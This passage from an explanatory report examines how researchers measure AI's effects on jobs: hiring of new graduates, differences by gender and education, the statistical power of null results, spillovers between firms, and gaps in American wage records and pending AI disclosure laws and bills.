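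Workers' losses after a layoff also depend on the country. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to records from seven European countries and found losses about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden. So even if Danish workers turn out to lose little from AI, workers elsewhere could lose much more from the same number of layoffs.

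No estimates of this kind seem to exist yet for layoffs caused by generative AI. Producing them would require knowing which layoffs AI caused, and an employer's announcement is weak evidence of that. Past losses may also be a poor guide. A laid-off factory worker could sometimes find the same work at another factory, but if AI reduces demand for an occupation everywhere, there may be few similar jobs.

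### People who were never hired

A 22-year-old who never got a first job has no earlier employer, earnings or separation date. The method can't include that person because it needs earlier earnings to calculate a loss.

This gap is serious because much of the evidence on AI points to hiring. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, used American household surveys to track how often people find and lose jobs. Since large language models arrived, the chance of finding work has fallen more for unemployed people from jobs with high AI exposure and adoption than for other unemployed people. The job-loss rate for workers in these jobs has hardly changed relative to other groups. A study that followed only laid-off workers would miss most of this.

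Education records can help researchers find people who were never hired. Researchers would start with everyone who finished a course in a given year and look for them in payroll records. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who graduate in one year, 300 find jobs exposed to AI within twelve months, 600 find other jobs and 100 find none. Among 1,000 who graduate three years later, the numbers are 240, 620 and 140. Nobody has been laid off, but 60 fewer graduates have entered exposed jobs and 40 more are without work.

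Researchers could connect this with AI by comparing universities whose graduates usually joined firms that later adopted AI with similar universities whose graduates usually joined other firms. The Nordic countries could do this for nearly all graduates because their education and pay registers use the same identity numbers. The US Census Bureau already links graduates of some universities to LEHD, but LEHD doesn't record occupations, so the linked data can only show which industry graduates joined.

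Frank and colleagues use a similar design with 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They compare a graduating class's share of new exposed jobs with its share of all new jobs. If the class of 2022 fills 10% of all first jobs that start in a month but only 9% of the most exposed ones, its gap is −10%. The classes of 2013 to 2020 had very similar gaps in their first two years. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse in exposed jobs, but their shortfall began before ChatGPT came out. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, so the shortfall wasn't specific to exposed work.

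LinkedIn profiles can't fully replace education records, because Frank and colleagues' study leaves out anyone with no recorded job within three years of graduating. The results also depend on how long each class is followed. In the full data, 2023 graduates who entered exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their classmates. When the researchers followed every class for the same twelve months, those graduates had found work faster, by about as much as before the pandemic.

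### Education

Exposure generally rises with education and pay, although Brookings finds that it dips at the very top. Graduates also use AI more than other people in equally exposed jobs. In the European survey, exposure and use were more strongly linked among graduates, even within the same occupation, and among workers with more say in how their workplace operates.

It is unclear whether this has helped or hurt graduates. In September 2025, people with four-year degrees made up a record 25% of unemployed Americans, according to Times Higher Education's *Graduate unemployment ‘another whip’ to attack US sector* (2025). But that share can rise without any graduate's prospects getting worse. Suppose the unemployment rate stays at 3% for graduates and 6% for everyone else. If graduates grow from 30% to 40% of the workforce, their share of the unemployed rises from 18% to 25%.

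Unemployment rates avoid this problem. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* finds that the rate for the youngest people with advanced degrees has jumped since early 2022 as no other group's has. It suggests possible reasons besides AI, including federal hiring freezes and delayed science grants, which would hit new PhDs especially hard. The ADP data are similarly ambiguous, since accounting for education removes about half the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers.

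Frank and colleagues tested whether AI had made graduates' skills worthless by comparing course syllabuses with the tasks AI can help with. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of these tasks found jobs slightly faster and had slightly higher starting pay. But the extra pay that came with a first job more exposed to AI shrank by roughly 70%. The skills therefore seem to have kept some value, even as the jobs that use them most lost much of their pay advantage. Both results are tentative because the pay figures are Revelio's estimates and the syllabuses date from 2017 or earlier.

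### Women and men

In the European survey, 13.8% of men and 9.7% of women used generative AI at work. The gap grows slightly when the study accounts for education and seniority. It is widest in the most exposed fifth of jobs, where men were 7.5 percentage points more likely than women in the same occupation to use AI, and there was almost no gap in the least exposed fifth. In the 11 Danish occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard studied, women were 16 percentage points less likely to have used ChatGPT for work, and a gap remained between colleagues with similar tasks. Women more often said they needed training, while men who didn't use it more often blamed their employer's restrictions. The gap may be closing. *From Exposure to Adoption* cites later research by Bick and colleagues that found much smaller differences by late 2025.

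Danish women use AI less than men, but this doesn't seem to have cost them much pay so far, since chatbots had no detectable effect on users' earnings. This could change if employers start to promote or hire people for their AI skills.

Women may be more at risk because of the jobs they hold. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, rated occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million have high exposure and low capacity to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, and Brookings reports that about 86% of them are women. These 6.1 million workers are concentrated in smaller cities, particularly university towns and mid-sized places in the Mountain West and Midwest,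 rather than in San Jose or New York, so targeting help by exposure alone would send it to the wrong places.

These are forecasts of who would struggle, not counts of people who have lost jobs. The few measured results for men and women point in different directions. In Sweden, employment in exposed jobs fell more for young women than for young men, though outdated occupation codes make that fall uncertain. Huang found that AI adoption in American commuting zones before 2022 hurt men's employment more than women's. AI did different work in those years, so the result is weak evidence of how chatbots will affect clerical jobs.

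## How much job loss could these studies miss, and which data would show it?

Many of the studies described so far found no statistically significant effect of AI on employment, which economists call a null result. A null result can mean that AI had no effect or that the effect was too small for the study to detect.

Unemployment rates show how easily researchers can miss job losses. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of American occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. This looks like good evidence against displacement. But suppose AI had steadily displaced 5% of the exposed workers over 39 months, or 0.128% a month. In their study of null results, Meng and Chen assume that a quarter of displaced workers become unemployed (others may move straight to another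 job or stop looking). They also assume that 45% of the unemployed leave unemployment each month, so the average spell lasts 2.2 months. The exposed workers' unemployment rate would then rise by only

0.128 × 0.25 × 2.2 = 0.07 percentage points

Massenkoff and McCrory made a similar comparison and estimated that the smallest gap they could detect was about one percentage point. By the same calculation, AI would have to displace 1.8% of exposed workers every month to produce a gap that large.

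Losses among young workers can also be too small to notice in a total for all ages. Young people held about 8% of jobs in the exposed Danish occupations. If they hold a similar share of exposed American jobs, the 19% shortfall in the ADP records would reduce total employment in those jobs by only about 1.5%.

### A benchmark based on saved time

Meng and Chen judge how much displacement the null results rule out by comparing them with "full conversion," in which all the time that workers save with AI turns into lost jobs. American workers reported saving 2.2% of their hours by mid-2026, so full conversion would mean about 22 fewer jobs for every 1,000. Actual losses could be smaller, since most people who save time seem to spend at least some of it on other work. They could also be larger, because no employee reports saving time when a chatbot answers customers by itself, and a firm that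 expects AI to improve may cut more work than AI has saved so far.

Meng and Chen re-estimated two comparisons of more and less exposed occupations, using the Current Population Survey. One follows a design by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, and the other a design by Bharat Chandar, one of the authors of the ADP study. They assume that employment in each occupation responds to AI as follows:

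change in ln L(o) = −q × D × u(o)

Here u(o) is the occupation's exposure, and D converts exposure into the share of work time spent using AI. The response, q, is the fall in log employment per unit of AI time. Under full conversion, q equals the time saved per hour of AI use.

In the Budget Lab comparison, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The more exposed group spends about 12.8 percentage points more of its work time using AI than the less exposed group. (This figure is implied by the study's results.)
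2. Workers report saving 0.36 hours for each hour of AI use. The more exposed group therefore saves 12.8 × 0.36 = 4.6 points more of its time.
3. If all that time became lost jobs, employment in the more exposed group would fall by about 4.6 log points relative to the other group.
4. The survey's margin of error includes falls of up to 5.0 log points. Dividing 5.0 by 12.8 gives 0.39, the largest q that fits the data. Since 0.39 is above 0.36, the survey can't exclude full conversion.

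| | Budget Lab design | Chandar design |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Early 2022 to early 2026 | Late 2022 to early 2025 |
| Estimated relative change in exposed jobs, log points | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Margin of error | −5.0 to +7.6 | −4.9 to +6.3 |
| Change under full conversion (approximate) | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Largest q that fits the data | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| q under full conversion | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Both central estimates are slightly positive, so neither comparison is evidence that AI has eliminated jobs. But a study like this would probably miss full conversion if it happened. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance, is about a quarter of the width of the margin of error, or 3.2 log points in the Budget Lab comparison. A real fall of 4.6 log points would therefore produce a statistically significant result only about 30% of the time. Researchers usually aim for an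 80% chance of detecting an effect, called 80% power, which here requires an effect of 9 log points, or 2.8 times the standard error.

Meng and Chen also compared employment growth in 686 occupations, using a large government survey of employers. If their central estimate stayed the same, their standard error would have to be 51% to 64% smaller to exclude full conversion. Halving a standard error normally takes four times as much data, and researchers can't quadruple the number of occupations. They can get more data by comparing the same occupation across employers, which requires linked records that include occupations.

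### How much the benchmark depends on its assumptions

Meng and Chen chose which occupations to include, and how to match and weight them, after they knew the relevant results. The gap between 0.39 and 0.36 is also small. One version of the Budget Lab comparison, which removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, excluded full conversion when the researchers estimated its margin of error from 499 random resamples of the data. With nearly two million resamples, the upper bound is 0.38 and the comparison no longer excludes full conversion. This makes only a limited difference, because a study that barely excluded 100% conversion would still allow 90%.

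The calculation assumes that employment responds to AI time the same way in every occupation, and that more and less exposed jobs would have grown at the same rate without AI. It also assumes that AI use in one group doesn't affect employment in the other. If people who lose more exposed jobs take less exposed ones, that last assumption fails and the measured gap is too large.

Perhaps the weakest part is Meng and Chen's assumption that AI time rises in proportion to exposure. If the slope were more than 10% steeper than they assume, the Budget Lab comparison would rule out full conversion. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, however, the slope was only 0.23 times as steep as they assume (margin of error −0.09 to 0.56). If the same were true of individual occupations, the more exposed group would use AI for only about 3 percentage points more of its time. Full conversion would then open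 a gap of about 1 log point, which researchers would have almost no chance of detecting in this survey.

The Danish linked records allow a tighter limit, at least for young workers. Meng and Chen put chatbot use 35 percentage points higher among workers at workplaces that encourage it, and the time each user saves at about 3% of working hours. Those workplaces therefore save about 1% more of their hours than others. Humlum and Vestergaard's results are consistent with a fall in young people's jobs of at most about 0.36% of all jobs at these workplaces. So at most about 36% of the extra saved time could have turned into lost jobs for young people, or 43% with a different estimate of chatbot use. This limit assumes that older workers lost no jobs, and it covers only differences between workplaces that encourage chatbots and those that don't.

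### When AI affects the comparison group

If AI changes employment by A per cent at adopters and by N per cent at other firms, a comparison of the two groups measures A − N. The total effect is

p × A + (1 − p) × N

where p is the adopters' share of jobs. The next table shows how far apart the two can be when adopters have 40% of an industry's jobs.

| Invented case | Adopters | Other firms | Comparison, percentage points | Total effect |
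|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters take customers from rivals | +3% | −5% | +8 | −1.8% |
| Other firms hire the people adopters don't | −6% | +4% | −10 | 0 |
| All firms hire less because they expect AI to do the work | −5% | −5% | 0 | −5% |

Asking employers about their own decisions doesn't solve the problem, because a firm that loses a contract to a rival may not know that the rival's low bid depended on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) gives an example from trade. Between 2004 and 2011, American employers who made mass layoffs attributed an average of 11,000 layoffs a year to moving work abroad. Researchers who later compared industries found that imports from China were associated with a loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year. The first figure is narrower, since it counts only mass layoffs and only work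 that the employer itself moved, but a survey of AI layoffs would leave out the same kinds of loss.

Comparing whole local markets captures more of the total effect. Researchers would add up an industry's employment in each city, at both adopters and their rivals, and compare cities where adoption grew quickly with cities where it grew slowly. If one law firm takes a client from another in the same city, and the same number of lawyers do the work, the city's total doesn't change. This should work reasonably well for accountants and lawyers with local clients, but less well for software companies, whose rivals may be anywhere in the world. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that clerical jobs are spread fairly evenly across the country. That may help displaced clerks find other work nearby, but it also gives researchers smaller differences between cities to study.

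An experiment would be better still. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, suggests that an AI company could offer subscription discounts to randomly chosen firms. To measure spillovers as well, the company could offer discounts to 80% of firms in some cities and 20% in others, choosing the cities at random too. If firms without a discount then shrank by 3% in the first group of cities and by 1% in the second, the 2-point difference would be the effect of having more rivals with discounted AI.

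### Firms that act before they adopt

A firm may stop hiring months before its AI system arrives. Suppose such a firm shrinks from 100 staff to 95 by the time it starts using AI, and to 92 six months later, while similar firms stay at 100. The plan to adopt AI has reduced its staff by eight, but a researcher who measures from the day of adoption finds a loss of only three. A researcher who assumes the earlier decline would have continued expects 90 staff, and concludes that AI saved two jobs.

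Researchers can reduce this problem by using the date a firm decided to adopt AI, for example from a signed contract or an announcement, instead of the date it first used it. The Census Bureau's biweekly business survey asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next year, as Beech notes. If researchers linked those answers to payroll records, they could check whether hiring slowed once a firm began planning to adopt AI.

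Staggered access within a firm also helps. If a company gives an AI tool to its offices in random order, its expectations about AI and whatever led it to adopt AI affect early and late offices alike, so the difference between them comes from having the tool. But this comparison would miss a company-wide hiring freeze, and early offices may take over work from late ones. The design is therefore better at measuring output per worker than at counting lost jobs.

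Experiments that vary access to AI cannot fully measure hiring freezes that happen because firms expect AI to become more capable. To measure those, researchers would need to know what managers believe about AI and compare managers whose beliefs differ for reasons unrelated to their business.

### When nearly every firm uses AI

More than half of surveyed Danish firms already use AI. If that share keeps rising, researchers will run out of firms to compare adopters with. For a fixed number of firms, the margin of error of a simple comparison is proportional to

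1 / √(p × (1 − p))

where p is now the share of firms that have adopted. It is smallest when half the firms have adopted, and 2.3 times as large when 95% have. The remaining 5% would probably also be unusual, perhaps because they do little office work or are about to close.

Using earlier adopters as the comparison group can hide job losses. Suppose AI reduces employment at every adopter by 2% a year for several years. A firm that adopts in 2027 loses 2% of its jobs that year, and so does a firm that adopted in 2024. The difference between them is zero, so AI seems to have no effect.

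Researchers can instead compare firms that use AI a lot with firms that use it a little. Chandar proposes measuring adoption on a continuous scale, using spending or the number of users, conversations or tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process). Firms still choose how much AI to use, so growing firms may use more of it. Random discounts would help too, and companies could randomise access to new tools, such as agents that work alone. But researchers can no longer run an experiment on firms' first access to chatbots, so the records from 2022 to 2026, when many firms still had no AI, will remain important.

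### What the records lack

These designs need data that American records mostly don't contain.

| Missing information | What goes wrong without it | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | A firm can replace clerks with engineers and show no change | Job titles in state wage records |
| Hours | A shorter working week looks like a pay cut | Hours in state wage records |
| Intensity of AI use | One chatbot subscription counts as much as a rebuilt business | Spending or usage data |
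| Contractors | A firm can stop using freelancers and show no job loss | Tax forms for independent contractors |
| Timely output | A slump looks like displacement | Up-to-date company revenue and prices |
| Consistent questions | A change of wording looks like a change in AI use | Old and new questions asked side by side |

Some states have started to fill the first two gaps. For *The case for enhanced wage records* (2026), Evermore and Raderman interviewed officials in states that ask employers for more than each worker's name, Social Security number and pay. Alaska has collected occupations since the 1980s, and Washington collects hours. Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data. The feds could too* reports that ten states in the study comprehensively collect occupation, hours or location. The America First Policy Institute's *Modernizing Employment Data Act* (2026), a model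 law for other states, would require all three.

Employers may not fill in extra fields accurately. Some give all their staff the same occupation code, so a hospital's cleaners appear as doctors. Others report head office as every worker's location. Asking for a job title and using software to assign the code might work better, and some states are considering it.

Contractors matter because firms can move work off their payroll without reducing the amount of work. In the 1990s, American manufacturers used so many staffing-agency workers that counting them could change whether factory production jobs appeared to rise or fall, according to the Congressional Research Service. Tax forms would show many independent contractors, but researchers typically wait one to two years for the data.

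The U.S. Census Bureau has changed the AI questions in its biweekly *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* as the technology has changed. In the *Proposed Supplement Questions* for an earlier AI supplement, it asked firms to choose from a list that included biometrics and marketing automation. In the 2025 supplement, it asks how firms use AI, including generative AI, across their business functions. The newer questions are probably more useful, but researchers can't easily follow one firm's answers from one version to the next.

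The bureau has not linked its AI surveys to LEHD, though doing so seems technically possible. The Congressional Research Service writes that the bureau's surveys can be linked with businesses' employment histories, and Chequer and colleagues' use of tax forms also suggests this.

### What employers disclose about layoffs

Several states have tried asking employers directly. Since 2025, New York has required firms to disclose whether a mass layoff is related to AI. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that no firm cited AI in its notices in the first year. Yet in the first eleven months of 2026, employers across the country attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas.

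Neither figure is reliable. A chief executive may prefer to blame AI for layoffs caused by falling sales, and an employer filing a legal notice has reasons to leave AI out. Layoff notices also exclude small employers, and they can't show hires that never happened.

Other states are going further. Starting in July 2027, California's SB 951, signed in September 2026, will require employers to give notice of mass layoffs caused by AI. The state must publish quarterly totals and study how AI affects hiring, which may be more informative than the notices. Connecticut's disclosure rules took effect in October. In June, New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI and hiring, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The governor had not signed it by early September, when *New York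 lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) was published.

### Federal plans and bills

The most concrete federal plan is to add questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey, in which people report how they spent one day. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reports that the questions should run for two years from January 2027. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) took comments until 8 September, and in July the plan still needed approval from the White House budget office. The survey would show which activities people use AI for and how AI use varies with time spent on work and leisure. It could also improve calculations like Meng and Chen's, which need AI hours by occupation, though probably only for broad occupational groups. It would not show what happened at each person's employer.

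The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving federal survey data collection on AI's workforce impacts* proposes three monthly questions for the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households, including whether people use generative AI for work and how often. Researchers could then follow AI users and non-users in the same occupation, instead of treating everyone in an exposed occupation as a user.

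Congress has many proposals, but none of the following seems to have become law by early December 2026.

- The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (2026), or AWARE Act, would make the Bureau of Labor Statistics collect data on AI use at work. A House committee approved it in June, according to Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection*.
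- The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would add survey questions, encourage firms to share data on their AI use, and require them to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs. It had a Senate hearing in July, which Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes.
- The AI DATA Act would modernise existing surveys, including the monthly one on job openings, hires and layoffs, according to Senator Kelly's office (2026). PolicySoup's *S. 4742 (119th)* lists it as being with a Senate committee.
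- The Workforce Transparency Act would set up a voluntary federal scheme, and is also with a Senate committee, according to the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*.
- The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies and federal agencies to report layoffs related to AI. Senators introduced it in 2025 and House members introduced a version in June 2026.

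At the Senate hearing, the economist Liya Palagashvili asked for linking firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and pay, and for adding occupations to wage records. Both would directly help with these problems. A group of senators had already asked the statistical agencies to link data with one another, in a letter that Senator Young's office published.

AI companies could supply the data on intensity of AI use that government surveys lack. Google has endorsed several of the workforce bills in Congress. But no AI company seems to have published a randomised pricing experiment that tracks employment, or given researchers usage data they can match to employers' payroll records.

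### Privacy, paperwork and delay

Adding detail to records makes people easier to identify. A record that gives a worker's occupation, postcode and pay may identify the only vet in a small town, even without a name. Usage logs are more sensitive because they can contain clients' documents or a worker's private questions. To protect privacy, researchers can work with coded identifiers in secure facilities, and AI companies could supply monthly usage totals for each employer instead of conversations. These protections take time, as the delay to Chequer and colleagues' chatbot results suggests.

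Employers also have to fill in the forms, and Evermore and Raderman report that payroll companies and other firms operating in several states object to different requirements in each. State agencies have little money to check the answers because inflation-adjusted federal funding for running unemployment insurance has fallen by a third since the mid-2000s. Efforts to reduce paperwork can also remove useful questions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* objects to a Census Bureau plan to stop asking firms for details of their software spending, and proposes adding a question on AI spending instead.

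New data will arrive slowly. If the AWARE Act became law at the start of 2027, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could wait until mid-2028 to begin collecting data. The government's next list of occupations is also due in 2028, so jobs that AI creates before then may be hard to find in official statistics. LEHD data lag by only four to six months. Linking them to the answers firms have already given about AI would require no new forms, and would cover years when many firms had not yet adopted AI. The linked data still wouldn't show workers' occupations in most states, but researchers could compare hiring, departures and pay at adopters and other firms across most of the American workforce.
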